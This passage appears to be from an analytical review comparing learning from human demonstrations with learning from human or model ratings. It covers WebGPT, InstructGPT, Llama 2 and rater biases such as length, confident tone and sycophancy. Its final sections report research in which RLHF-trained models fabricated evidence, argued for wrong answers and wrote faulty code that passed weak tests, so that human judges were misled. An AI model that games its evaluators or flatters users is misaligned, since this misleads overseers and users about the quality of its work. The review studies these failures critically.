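In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) came closer to a fair comparison between demonstrations and judgements by hiring people to demonstrate the task. Contractors answered questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. They searched the web through a text-only browser, saved passages as references and wrote an answer based on them. The researchers trained versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model at the time, to imitate about 6,000 of these sessions. Contractors also made about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of the models' answers, which the researchers used to train reward models.

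The best system, which had 175 billion parameters, drafted 64 answers to each question and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. On new questions, raters preferred its answers to the demonstrators' 56% of the time. The instructions for writing and for judging stressed much the same criteria, so this result is better evidence than the Reddit summaries that ratings can help a model outperform its demonstrators.

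The raters also preferred this system to the same model without the selection step 68% of the time. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the two rates imply that raters would have preferred the imitation-only model's answers to the demonstrators' only about 37% of the time. Selection by the reward model more than made up for that shortfall. Part of the gain may come from having 64 attempts, since a demonstrator who wrote many answers and let a colleague choose among them would probably do better too.

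Reinforcement learning against the same reward model helped less. Its answers were preferred to the imitation model's in 58% of comparisons, and it added little when combined with selection. Nakano and colleagues suspected over-optimisation, because the reward model was trained mostly on answers from imitation and selection, with few from reinforcement learning.

Their figures also allow a rough version of the comparison missing from the Reddit study. A demonstration took about 15 minutes and a comparison about 10, so the demonstrations took some 1,550 hours in total and the comparisons some 3,590. Spending those 3,590 hours on further demonstrations would have more than tripled their number. Each doubling of the demonstrations raised the imitation model's reward score by about 0.13. If that trend had continued, the extra demonstrations would have added about 0.22 to the score, enough to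 beat the original imitation model 56% of the time. With the comparisons, the win rate was 68%. This estimate extends a trend past the data and ignores the computation needed to generate 64 answers, but it suggests that collecting comparisons was the better use of time if the aim was to please the raters.

### InstructGPT and its forty contractors

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations, rank outputs and carry out the main evaluations for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers tested candidates on both ranking and writing, with soft cut-offs of 75% agreement with the researchers' own rankings and an average score of 6 out of 7 for sample answers to sensitive prompts. The paper describes a single team and doesn't list who did which job, so the overlap between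 writers and rankers was large but may not have been complete.

If the same people wrote and ranked answers, a difference between the two signals is harder to attribute to a difference in taste. In the main result, however, raters compared two models, and preferred InstructGPT to the imitation model 73.4% of the time. The imitation model may have been worse than the contractors' answers it learned from, as the imitation model in the WebGPT study apparently was, so this result does not show that the contractors could recognise better work than they could write.

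The demonstrations and rankings also covered different prompts. Contractors wrote about 89% of the prompts behind the demonstrations, many of them variations on one template, whereas customers sent in about 80% of the prompts behind the rankings. The main evaluation used customers' prompts, so the reward model had been trained mostly on the kind of request that appeared in the test, but the imitation model had not. Some of the 73.4% could come from this better match rather than from any advantage of judging over writing.

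The raters also influenced the imitation model. Ouyang and colleagues chose its final version by its reward-model score, and they trained it for 16 passes through the data even though its predictions of new demonstrations began to worsen after one. More passes had raised both the reward score and the human ratings. In WebGPT, too, tuning the imitation model using human evaluations and reward scores closed much of the gap that the researchers had first seen between imitation and reinforcement learning. Some reports that imitation is weak may therefore reflect careless training.

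| Study | Who wrote the demonstrations | Wins against human-written answers | Wins against an imitation model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Reddit users, about their own posts | 61% (small model), about 70% (large) | About 67%, implied |
| Nakano and colleagues | Contractors, with criteria close to the raters' | 56% | 68% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Contractors from the team that also ranked | Not the main measure | 73% |

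### The raters set the target and marked the result

In each study, people chose between outputs, a model learned to produce outputs that people would choose, and then people chose again. The final evaluation therefore closely resembled the training signal. A high win rate shows that training achieved its target, which was worth establishing because training could have failed, but it doesn't show that the target was good. If raters favor confident prose, a model that learns to write confidently will win the final evaluation for the same reason that it scored well in training.

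The imitation model is at a disadvantage when outputs are compared by vote, because it learns to write like the demonstrators, who were not trying to win votes. A test of how closely an output resembled a skilled person's writing would have favored imitation instead. ROUGE is roughly such a test, and the Reddit models trained on ratings scored slightly below the imitation models on it.

Ouyang and colleagues brought in raters who had produced none of the training data, and they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original raters did. This rules out the possibility that the model had only learned the quirks of the original forty people, but the test would not detect a bias that most people share. Nakano and colleagues hired new contractors to compare their model's answers with Reddit's most popular ones, gave them minimal instructions and removed the citations from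 the model's answers. The contractors preferred the model's answers 69% of the time, although many questions on that forum receive only a few low-effort answers.

Both teams also reported signs that the models had picked up raters' tastes. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT replied that nobody could predict the result accurately and listed factors such as the cannonball's weight and the pumpkin's material. The researchers thought this habit came partly from telling raters to reward humility. WebGPT's raters judged whether the references supported an answer, without doing their own research. Nakano and colleagues warned that this rewarded the model for picking references that raters would find convincing, even where these misrepresented the evidence. They also found that raters had trouble spotting subtle fabrications.

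The tests that used an independent standard did not separate the effect of demonstrations from that of ratings. WebGPT gave true answers to 75% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a set built around popular misconceptions, and did better than GPT-3. But WebGPT had a web browser, demonstrations and ratings, while GPT-3 had none of these, so the test doesn't show which of them helped. On tasks that required sticking to a given text, InstructGPT invented facts about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%). This comparison doesn't separate the effects of demonstrations and rankings either, because GPT-3 had learned from neither.

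### Does imitation have a ceiling?

A year later, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) generalised findings like these in *LLAMA 2*, Meta's report on its Llama 2 models. They wrote that a model trained on demonstrations is "capped by the writing abilities of the most skilled annotators". They argued that even good annotators write with uneven quality, and a model that imitates them learns their poor answers along with their good ones. Annotators vary less when they compare answers, so a reward model soon learns to give low scores to the worst ones. The language model may also write something that no annotator would have written, but annotators can still recognise its merit, much as people who cannot paint can criticise a painting.

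The report's evidence mainly shows that successive versions of the model gave fewer bad answers, not that the model surpassed the best annotator. Touvron and colleagues also compared 180 handwritten answers with samples from their imitation model and were surprised to find the model often competitive. This doesn't settle whether the best annotator sets a limit, because we would expect the model to roughly match its annotators either way. They stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540 and moved their effort to comparisons, eventually gathering more than 1.4 million.

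A mathematical result makes the question more precise. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, considered k experts who each contribute an equal share of the training data. A perfect imitator of the mixture gives each answer the average of the probabilities that the experts give it. Its expected reward is then the average of theirs:

R(imitator) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_k) / k,

which can never exceed the largest of R₁ to R_k. So plain imitation, with answers drawn at random from the learned distribution, only reaches the average expert. That is a lower limit than the one in the Llama 2 report.

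The limit disappears when the model stops drawing its answers at random. Language models have a setting called temperature, and lowering it shifts probability towards the answers the model is already most likely to give. Near zero, the model almost always gives its top answer, which amounts to a majority vote among the people it learned from. Suppose three chess players each understand one type of position perfectly and choose at random among ten moves in the other two types. Each player finds the best move 40% of the time (⅓ × 1 + ⅔ × 0.1). A model that simply imitates the three also plays the best move 40% of the time in any position, and each of the other nine moves about 6.7% of the time. At a temperature near zero, it plays the best move almost every time, although it learned only from those three players.

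Zhang and colleagues tested this on real chess games. They trained models of 50 million parameters on human games from the website Lichess, excluding players above a chosen rating. The training data contained only moves and results. At a temperature of 0.001, a model trained on players rated up to 1000 performed at about 1500, and so did one trained on players rated up to 1300. Performance was measured by success against a chess engine, so it did not depend on raters' preferences. Most of the improvement came from a small share of positions, which fits the idea that weak players lose through occasional blunders and that different players blunder in different places.

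A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass its sources, which the researchers attributed to less variety in its data. A majority vote can only remove errors that the voters do not share. If two of the three players in the invented example made the same wrong move, the mixture would give that move a probability of about 67%, and a low temperature would make the model play it every time.

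Imitation therefore does not always limit a model to the level of its best annotator. Nakano and colleagues had noted that imitation might beat the demonstrators by being less noisy. In the news data of Stiennon and colleagues, T5, a model that had learned only by imitating the human summaries, scored 5.92 out of 7, while those summaries scored 5.54. However, these scores came from raters, and the human summaries were poor.

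However, noise removal does not account for the earlier results. In the final evaluation of the Reddit summaries, every model ran at a temperature of zero, and raters still preferred the large imitation model's summaries to the posters' own only 43% of the time. Chess also suits majority voting unusually well, because a position offers only a few dozen legal moves and many players choose the same one. Two people almost never write the same paragraph, so majority voting can apply to the next word but not directly to a whole argument.

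Voting also fails where comparisons should help most. On the invented Prompt 1, only five of the hundred demonstrators could write the superb answer, so an imitation model at a low temperature gives the plain one every time, although most raters preferred the superb one. Imitation can therefore outdo its sources by dropping their scattered mistakes, but it cannot distinguish those mistakes from answers that are rare because they are difficult. A developer who wants more of these difficult answers from imitation has to find demonstrators who produce them routinely, which is one reason to fine-tune on established authors' books.

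### When a program checks the answer

Tasks with a ground truth avoid the circularity, because a program can check whether an answer is right. Two 2026 studies that used such tasks seem at first to disagree about whether models learn more from examples or from checks.

In *RESYN*, He, Weir and colleagues (2026) had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write programs that generate puzzles. Each program could produce any number of puzzles on a theme such as scheduling or path-finding, and came with code to check a proposed answer. The researchers kept 418 programs after filtering and used them to generate about 16,000 puzzles. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open 7-billion-parameter model, by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers.

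The researchers varied the source of the reward to test whether checking rules teach more than solutions do. In one version, the reward came from code that checked whether an answer was right. In another, Claude wrote and ran code to work out a reference answer, and the trained model earned a reward for matching it. In the third, Claude worked out the reference answer by reasoning in words. They tested the trained models on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 kinds of reasoning problem, and on a harder successor.

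| Source of the reward | BIG-Bench Hard | Harder successor |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 65.9% | 11.2% |
| Code that checks the answer | 75.2% | 14.6% |
| Reference answer from code | 74.9% | 14.2% |
| Reference answer from reasoning in words | 68.8% | 14.3% |

On the first benchmark, the checkers brought more than three times the improvement of the answers that Claude had reasoned out. He and colleagues attribute this to the generation–evaluation asymmetry: someone writing a checker only has to state what counts as a solution, without solving the puzzle. But in the middle rows, reference answers from code came within 0.3 points of the checkers, so most of the benefit seems to come from using a program instead of verbal reasoning. In the paper's printed example, the checker for a path-finding puzzle computes the cheapest route itself and compares it with the model's answer,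 which is no easier than producing the answer. On the harder benchmark, the three sources of reward gave nearly identical results.

All three versions also used reinforcement learning. The solutions served as answer keys, and the model was not trained to imitate them, so the experiment compares more accurate rewards with less accurate ones. It does not show how well imitating good solutions would have worked.

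Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, did test imitation. They built 1,877 puzzles about faulty AI training runs. Each puzzle shows a broken configuration with some log entries, and the solver must name the fault, calculate quantities and correct the settings. A program gives partial credit for each part. The solver was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a smaller relative of the model in the ReSyn study.

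The untrained model scored 0.309 out of 1 on the hard test set. Supervised fine-tuning on 1,200 correct answers raised this to 0.828. Adding 60 steps of reinforcement learning, with the checking program as the reward, raised it to 0.830. On the kinds of puzzle where the researchers had expected the largest benefit, the gain from this added step was 0.22 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.51, so they could not distinguish it from zero. On puzzles with unfamiliar wording and variations, the gain was 0.33 percentage points, and the interval (0.02 to 0.68) just excluded zero. Reinforcement learning without any demonstrations raised the untrained model's score only to 0.325.

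The model still had more to learn after imitation, since 17 points remained available on the hard set. Sagtani and Garg suggest an explanation that depends on the algorithm they used, GRPO. GRPO has the model write several answers to each puzzle, here eight, and strengthens those that score above the group's average. If all eight score 0.75, none is above average and the model learns nothing from that puzzle. This may have happened often after fine-tuning. On 95 of the 160 hard puzzles that the model had not fully mastered, three separate attempts earned identical scores, which suggests that it was repeating the same mistake and giving the checker no better answer to reward.

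Much of the contrast between the two studies comes from how their solutions were produced. The program that generated the puzzles about training runs had planted each fault, so every demonstration was correct and took almost no effort to produce. In the ReSyn experiment, Claude had to solve the puzzles, and its solutions from verbal reasoning were presumably wrong more often than its code. Checking should beat producing when the producer makes mistakes, which the program never did. Human demonstrators fall somewhere between the program and Claude, depending on the task.

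The experiments also tested different kinds of learning. Sagtani and Garg drew their training and test puzzles from the same 30 types, where 1,200 perfect examples can teach most of the required procedures, and even their unfamiliar puzzles came from the same generator. The ReSyn model trained on hundreds of types of puzzle and was then tested on benchmarks that its training had not covered directly. Training on more types helped. With the total number of puzzles held roughly constant, the score on BIG-Bench Hard was 75.2% with 400 types and 69.9% with 100. The amount of training also differed, at 400 steps against 60. Sagtani and Garg used one small model, one algorithm and a single training run, and they limit their claim to that scale.

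Neither checker resembles a person choosing between two long replies. Polished writing can't sway a program that recalculates the correct answer, so these experiments show what a model can learn from reliable judgements, but not how often human raters are reliable.

### When the rater is a model

Developers increasingly replace human raters with language models, as Swamy and colleagues did with GPT-4o, and some evidence suggests that models also judge better than they write. *The Future of Facts* reports that verification emerges before generation, so a model may recognise a correct statement before it can produce one. Experiments with PROFILE, a 2025 framework for studying what drives people's and models' preferences, found a generation–discrimination gap, in which models matched human preferences more closely when they chose between texts than when they wrote their own.

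Liu and colleagues (2025) found that ranking models by how well they write gives nearly the same order as ranking them by how well they judge. This is compatible with a gap between the two abilities. If three models write at levels 3, 5 and 7 on some scale and judge at levels 5, 7 and 9, the rankings are identical, but every model judges two levels above its writing. A close match between rankings does mean that a weak writer is likely to be a weak judge, so a developer who needs a rater for difficult work cannot expect a much weaker model to rate it well.

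A model's errors as a judge may also favour its own output. The research group Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that models preferred their own output to better human work. If a developer asks such a model to compare demonstrations with outputs like its own, it will tend to choose the outputs even when the demonstrations are better. Its ratings will then conflict with the demonstrations, just as they would if a model had surpassed its demonstrators.

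## Experiments on what sways raters

A win rate shows that raters preferred one text to another, but not which feature of the text decided it. Researchers can find out by producing versions that differ in one feature, such as confident wording, and checking whether the ratings change. It is hard to change only one feature, though, because a longer answer usually contains more information and a cautious one usually makes fewer claims that could be wrong. These experiments are most useful when researchers also measure quality independently, because a preference for confident answers does little harm if those answers are better.

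### Confident and complex wording

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had five language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides under hidden instructions about tone. The instructions asked for authoritative and persuasive answers, cautious and uncertain ones, complex language, or simple language, and a baseline had no such instruction. Separate groups of crowdworkers scored the 1,500 outputs for overall quality and marked errors. The researchers also checked about 300 outputs themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table leaves out refusals.

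| Instruction to the model | Outputs with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported factual errors about a third as often in assertive answers as in cautious ones, but the researchers found them twice as often in the assertive answers. The crowdworkers had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, so either they did not check or the confident tone made checking seem unnecessary.

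The 300 outputs were spread over five instructions, about 60 each, so the doubling in the last column depends on a few answers and could partly be chance. The researchers also acknowledge that their own annotations were not strictly unbiased. But these problems can hardly explain the 22-point gap between the two counts for assertive answers. Complex wording did not have the same effect. Crowdworkers reported similar rates of factual error in simple and complex answers, while the researchers found somewhat fewer errors in the complex ones.

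Telling the models to be cautious lowered their ratings much more than telling them to be assertive raised them. On a five-point scale, the average quality rating was 3.75 with no instruction, 3.84 with the assertive instruction and 2.95 with the cautious one. Part of the drop may reflect unhelpfulness, since the cautious instruction also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. Still, the models' default style was already close to what raters liked best.

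In an earlier part of the study, Hosking and colleagues measured how much each type of error lowered the overall score, and found that refusals lowered it most. Factual errors and misreadings of the prompt lowered it much less, presumably because a rater has to look for them. The crowdworkers also reported factual errors in 8.3% of the human-written reference texts, compared with 4.2 to 6.9% for the four models in that part. Because they judged the assertive answers so badly, this is weak evidence that the human writers were less accurate. A simple remedy, having raters first go through a list of possible errors, helped somewhat, as their overall scores then followed those errors more closely.

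The researchers also asked whether training on ratings makes models more assertive. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, was more assertive than the other models at the same level of rated quality. The researchers rightly call this result preliminary. The models came from different companies and differed in size and data, and the least assertive, Command 52B, had also learned from human preference scores.

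### Length

Raters preferred longer summaries in the Reddit experiments described above, and professional expertise does not seem to remove the preference. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 carry out 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, which they set by asking for more or less depth, precision and nuance. Practising lawyers preferred the version written to the higher standard in 66.9% of comparisons. However, that version was also longer 99.3% of the time, so a rater who always chose the longer document would have appeared almost perfect.

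To separate the two, the researchers kept each excellent document and reversed the length difference by generating a longer version of the weaker one. If the excellent document had 1,500 words and the weaker one 1,000, the new weaker version had about 2,000. Twelve of the lawyers, who had already judged the original pairs, then judged 300 of the new pairs. They chose the excellent document 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% with the original pairs.

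Yang and colleagues split the original preference into a part that goes with length, L, and a part that goes with everything else, Q:

before = 50% + Q + L,  after = 50% + Q − L.

Solving gives L = 13.3 points and Q = 7.0 points, so the lawyers would have chosen the excellent document about 57% of the time at equal length. On this model, two-thirds of their preference above chance was associated with length. The estimate is rough because there were so few lawyers, and anywhere from 6% to 57% of the original preference could be unrelated to length.

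The calculation assumes that only length changed. The new versions may also have contained more useful material, and a lawyer who preferred them for that reason was not biased. Two details suggest that the lawyers relied at least partly on a rule of thumb. In the original comparisons, their choices did not clearly depend on how much the two documents differed in length. The median comparison also took under two minutes, even though half of the original pairs differed by roughly 600 words or more, so many of the lawyers can't have read both documents closely.

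Hosking and colleagues found that quality ratings rose with length only until repetition became a problem. Replacing human raters with models is unlikely to weaken the preference for length. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue systems, measured a length bias of 12.9% in human judges and 17.3% in model judges. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four model judges compared summaries of 200 articles, and the longer summary won about 74% of the decided pairs. The winners were on average only 13 or 14 words longer than the losers. The 74% figure is not corrected for quality, so some of the longer summaries may have been better.

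### Formatting, jargon and vagueness

A trained model's bias toward a surface feature may come from the reward model's own errors rather than from the raters. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tests for this by altering answers to real users' questions to increase one feature. It then compares people's choices with those of reward models and of language models acting as judges.

The reward models agreed most with people on structure (formatting such as lists and headings), where the mismatch was about 15%. The mismatch was over 50% for jargon and vague statements, where the reward models chose the altered answers far more often than people did. Length and flattery fell in between.

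These two patterns need different fixes. If a model writes too much jargon because its reward model overrates jargon, a more accurate reward model will help, but more careful raters will not help much. For formatting, the reward model mostly reproduces what raters chose, so improving its accuracy would change little. Raters may be right to like formatted answers, since headings and lists can make a long answer easier to use. Comparing the reward model's preferences with people's cannot settle whether they are right, because the comparison treats people's choices as the standard.

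### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with and flatter users instead of giving an independent judgement. Sycophantic answers usually get higher ratings. In two experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), one with hypothetical conversations and one with live ones, participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones. They were also 13% more willing to use the sycophantic model again for similar questions.

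Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested how the effect depends on the amount of sycophancy. They compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, including a baseline with no special instructions. They instructed the "objective" version to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful. They instructed the mildly sycophantic version to be supportive but allowed it to raise problems, and the strongly sycophantic version to agree even at the expense of the facts.

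The four versions scored about the same on general-knowledge questions, between 53% and 54.3%. They differed much more when a simulated user kept arguing for wrong answers to questions from TruthfulQA, the test built around popular misconceptions. The objective version still gave the right answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the baseline, 44.7% for the mildly sycophantic version and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic one.

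The researchers then had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, each with one of the four versions. On five-point scales, the objective version averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, against 4.41 and 4.26 for the baseline. It also scored lowest of the four on respect. But the sycophantic versions did no better than the baseline on any of these measures.

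This resembles the result for assertiveness. The default model was already close to the level of flattery that people liked best, so shifting it towards accuracy lowered approval and making it more flattering didn't raise it. Too much flattery can even lower ratings. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants judged critical to extremely flattering responses to personal and workplace conflicts. Ratings rose from critical to neutral or affirmative responses, then fell once the flattery became obvious.

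Training can still push a model past this limit on how much agreement people like. If the comparisons contain only moderate amounts of agreement, the reward model is trained only on the range in which more agreement wins. It may then predict that even more agreement would also win, which can lead to over-optimisation. This may partly explain why a deployed model flatters more than users want, as GPT-4o did after an update in 2025.

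Naveed and Fain did not show that people prefer false answers, because they measured accuracy on factual questions but approval in policy discussions, where no answer was correct. Their instructions changed warmth as well as agreement, so participants may have disliked the objective version's manner rather than its judgements. Each participant used only one version, whereas an RLHF rater usually compares two answers side by side. In a second study, on email writing, the objective version's feedback did not lead to detectably better emails, so there is no sign that people gave lower ratings to an assistant that helped them more.

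### Word choice

Words such as "delve" and "intricate" became much more common in scientific abstracts after ChatGPT appeared. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, investigated whether raters are responsible. They first looked for words that a model uses more often after tuning. They took 9,853 abstracts from 2020 in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, and had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 continue the first half of each. The base version was trained only to predict text, while the Instruct version had further training, including direct preference optimisation on comparisons.

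The tuned model used 814 words significantly more often than its base model did, some of them far more often. It used "underscore" as a verb 124.9 times per million words, compared with 4.3 for the base model, and "nuanced" 51.4 times, compared with 0.6, an 84-fold increase. It also used 813 of the 814 words significantly more often than the scientists had in the real second halves of the abstracts.

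The scientists' text shows how skilled people write abstracts, although no one wrote it as demonstrations for Llama, and the tuned model had moved away from it. This alone does not show that the raters caused the shift. The tuned model had also learned from examples how to follow instructions, so the words could have come from those examples. Juzek and Ward consider comparisons the more likely source because they know of no evidence that the other kinds of training cause overuse. To test this, they needed to find out whether raters prefer texts containing these words.

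They had the tuned model write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts, working from keywords, and kept those of 90 to 110 words. They also removed any version that contained one of 21 notorious words such as "delve", which raters might recognise as a sign of AI writing. Each remaining version received a score, the sum over its words of

(frequency in the tuned model − frequency in the base model) / frequency in the base model,

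expressed as a percentage and divided by 1,000. A word that the tuned model uses twice as often as the base model adds 0.1, and "nuanced" adds about 8.3. For each abstract, the researchers paired the version with the highest score with the one with the lowest, and selected the 30 pairs with the largest differences and similar lengths. The average scores were 7.2 and 1.7.

The researchers recruited 400 people, nine in ten from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia, because technology companies often hire raters in poorer countries. They asked each person to choose between the two versions in 20 of the pairs. They excluded 158 people who failed at least one of the two attention checks and another 29 who finished too few items or answered too fast to have read them. That left 4,039 ratings, or about 135 per pair. Raters chose the word-rich version 52.4% of the time.

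Each person rated many pairs and each pair received many ratings, so the ratings are not independent. If they were, chance would produce a gap this large less than once in a hundred experiments. The researchers also fitted a model that allows for this dependence, but they report a test of whether the preference rate differs from zero, when it should be compared with one half. Their published figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points and a 95% interval from roughly 49% to 55.5%, which includes an even split. The experiment is therefore good evidence of a slight preference in these 30 pairs, but weaker evidence that raters would show it in new ones.

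Raters chose the word-rich version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and they suggest that the word may have stood out and put people off. If so, the experiment cannot explain "nuanced", the most extreme case on their list, unless the raters who originally trained such models liked the word before it became familiar.

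The researchers chose pairs with large differences in vocabulary. Two ordinary answers would usually differ less, so the average preference between them would probably be weaker. Llama wrote both versions in every pair, so nobody compared these words with a scientist's own prose. The word-rich versions may also have shared other stylistic features that raters liked, although the researchers read the pairs and found no clear pattern.

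Their previous experiment had found no such preference. For *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) recruited 201 people in India to compare pairs of abstracts rewritten by ChatGPT, one with at least three of 21 overused words and one with none. Across 607 ratings, the versions without the words did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. In half of the pairs, one version had "delve" in its opening sentence, and raters preferred the other version about 58% of the time. They showed no clear preference in the remaining pairs.

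The two results are compatible. The earlier experiment had 607 ratings, so its standard error was at least 2 percentage points and it could not have detected a preference of 2.4 points. It also required ChatGPT to fit specified words into texts where they might not belong, which can make the writing worse. The later experiment avoided this by selecting from versions the model had written freely.

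Neither experiment explains why raters would favour these words. Juzek and Ward suggest that hurried raters treat certain words as a sign of quality because such words are quicker to notice than good content. Another proposal is that the words are ordinary in the raters' own varieties of English, such as Nigerian English. The earlier study found no evidence of this in samples of several regional varieties.

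### How a slight preference can grow

A preference of 52.4% to 47.6% is too small to notice in one person's choices, but training combines many choices. If ratings are independent, a preference of this size is two standard errors from an even split after about 1,700 comparisons. Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2. A reward model trained on that much data can learn very small preferences if the words appear often enough.

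Reinforcement learning then enlarges the preference. If λ is the weight of the usual KL penalty, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

P₀(x) · exp(r(x)/λ),

where P₀ is the model before this training. The odds of one answer over another are therefore multiplied by exp(Δr/λ), where Δr is the difference between their rewards. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a 52.4% preference corresponds to Δr = ln(52.4/47.6), or about 0.096. The table shows what happens to a model that starts out equally likely to write either version.

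| Penalty weight λ | Odds multiplied by | How often the model writes the word-rich version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 52% |
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 72% |
| 0.05 | 6.8 | 87% |
| 0.02 | 122 | 99% |

With λ = 1, the model matches the raters' percentages. With a smaller penalty, it turns a slight preference into a near-certainty, because training favours the higher reward rather than reproducing the spread of human opinion. Juzek and Ward cite earlier work that found something similar for boldface and emoji, where subtle differences in the preference data led to substantial differences in behaviour.

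The calculation assumes perfect training and a reward model that has learned exactly the right gap. It also applies to a whole abstract with many favoured words, and the preference for any single word would be smaller. Even so, win rates near 50% are a poor reason to ignore a surface cue, because its effect also depends on how strongly training will optimize for it.

### Does training on approval hide mistakes?

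Most of these cues make a wrong answer more attractive without changing what it claims. A more serious problem would arise if training taught models to construct mistakes that people cannot catch. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this by comparing a model that imitated demonstrations with the same model after it was optimised for approval.

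In their reading task, a model had to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. The starting model was a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, trained on answers and arguments from an earlier study. The researchers then trained it further with either a task-specific reward model, trained on people's judgements of such arguments, or a general one, trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models.

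In their programming task, the starting model had learned to imitate correct solutions. There weren't enough human ratings to train a reward model, so the researchers used a stand-in for human approval, rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. They chose this stand-in because the people in a pilot study mostly judged programs by running a few simple tests.

The final judges were people in every case. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage, while ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program. The judges earned more money for correct judgements and did not know which model had produced an answer.

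| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong outputs that people accepted, before | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs that people accepted, after | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| Mistaken judgements, before | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Mistaken judgements, after | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |

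Accuracy barely changed. With the general reward, it went from about 52% before training to 50% after, on questions where guessing gives 50%. After training, people approved more of the model's answers although it was no better at the task, and they caught fewer of its mistakes.

The trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one case it supported a wrong answer with made-up economic statistics, and the reader cited them as a reason to agree. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. In one example, such a program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests. The starting model's program passed 58.3% but failed the first test a student tried.

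Wen and colleagues tested other explanations. The judges did not put less effort into evaluating the trained model's outputs, and the students spent slightly longer on its programs. Most judges became less accurate, so the result did not come from a few gullible people. When the researchers rewarded correctness directly, the model improved at the task and its mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward was the cause, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

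### What the models could see

The reward for the reading task had a more serious flaw than the paper disclosed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) report finding it while trying to build on the published code. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but during training the code cut them to fewer than 500. The researchers had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, and it judged that 86 to 88% no longer contained enough information to answer the question.

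The reward models had even less information. They received the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but no part of the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was. The trained model could rarely find the correct answer, so arguing more persuasively was almost the only way to raise its score. When the critics reran the original code, the model ended up answering about 98% of questions with the same letter, A or B.

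Chandna and colleagues then ran a corrected version with the general reward, in which both the model and the reward model saw the whole story. They also switched to Llama 3.1, which can handle longer texts, and had the model give its reasons before its answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. Their appendix says accuracy went from 36% to 70% during training, with an early dip while the model learned the required format. Either way, training on a reward learned from human preferences now made the model much more accurate.

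To find out which change mattered, they kept the new model and format but restored the shortened passages and the uninformed reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which shows that access to the story accounts for most of the gain. In their rerun of the original code, accuracy had fallen as the reward rose, but here it did not. The newer model or the request for reasons must explain that difference, but they did not have the computing time to test the two separately.

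Wen's team told the critics that it had limited the information deliberately, since real judges often cannot check everything either. That concern is realistic, and Lang and colleagues' partial-observation model, described earlier, predicts similar trouble when raters see too little. But the paper presented its results as a product of standard practice and did not mention these limits, so a reader would reasonably have assumed that the reward model was given the story.

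The critique did not repeat the human study, so it does not show how often people would accept the corrected model's mistakes. It also did not rerun the task-specific reward, although that had the same flaw. For programming, it only inspected the set-up, where about a third of the problem descriptions were also cut short and a limit of 384 tokens per program may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. It did not retrain the programming model without these restrictions.

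The human results of Wen and colleagues therefore still hold for the models they trained. People who had the passage in front of them and money at stake accepted many more wrong answers from a model after it was trained against a judge that could not check its answers. The paper no longer supports the broader claim that ordinary RLHF has this effect, at least for reading. The evidence for programming is weakened less, but the reward in that experiment was based on two easy tests.

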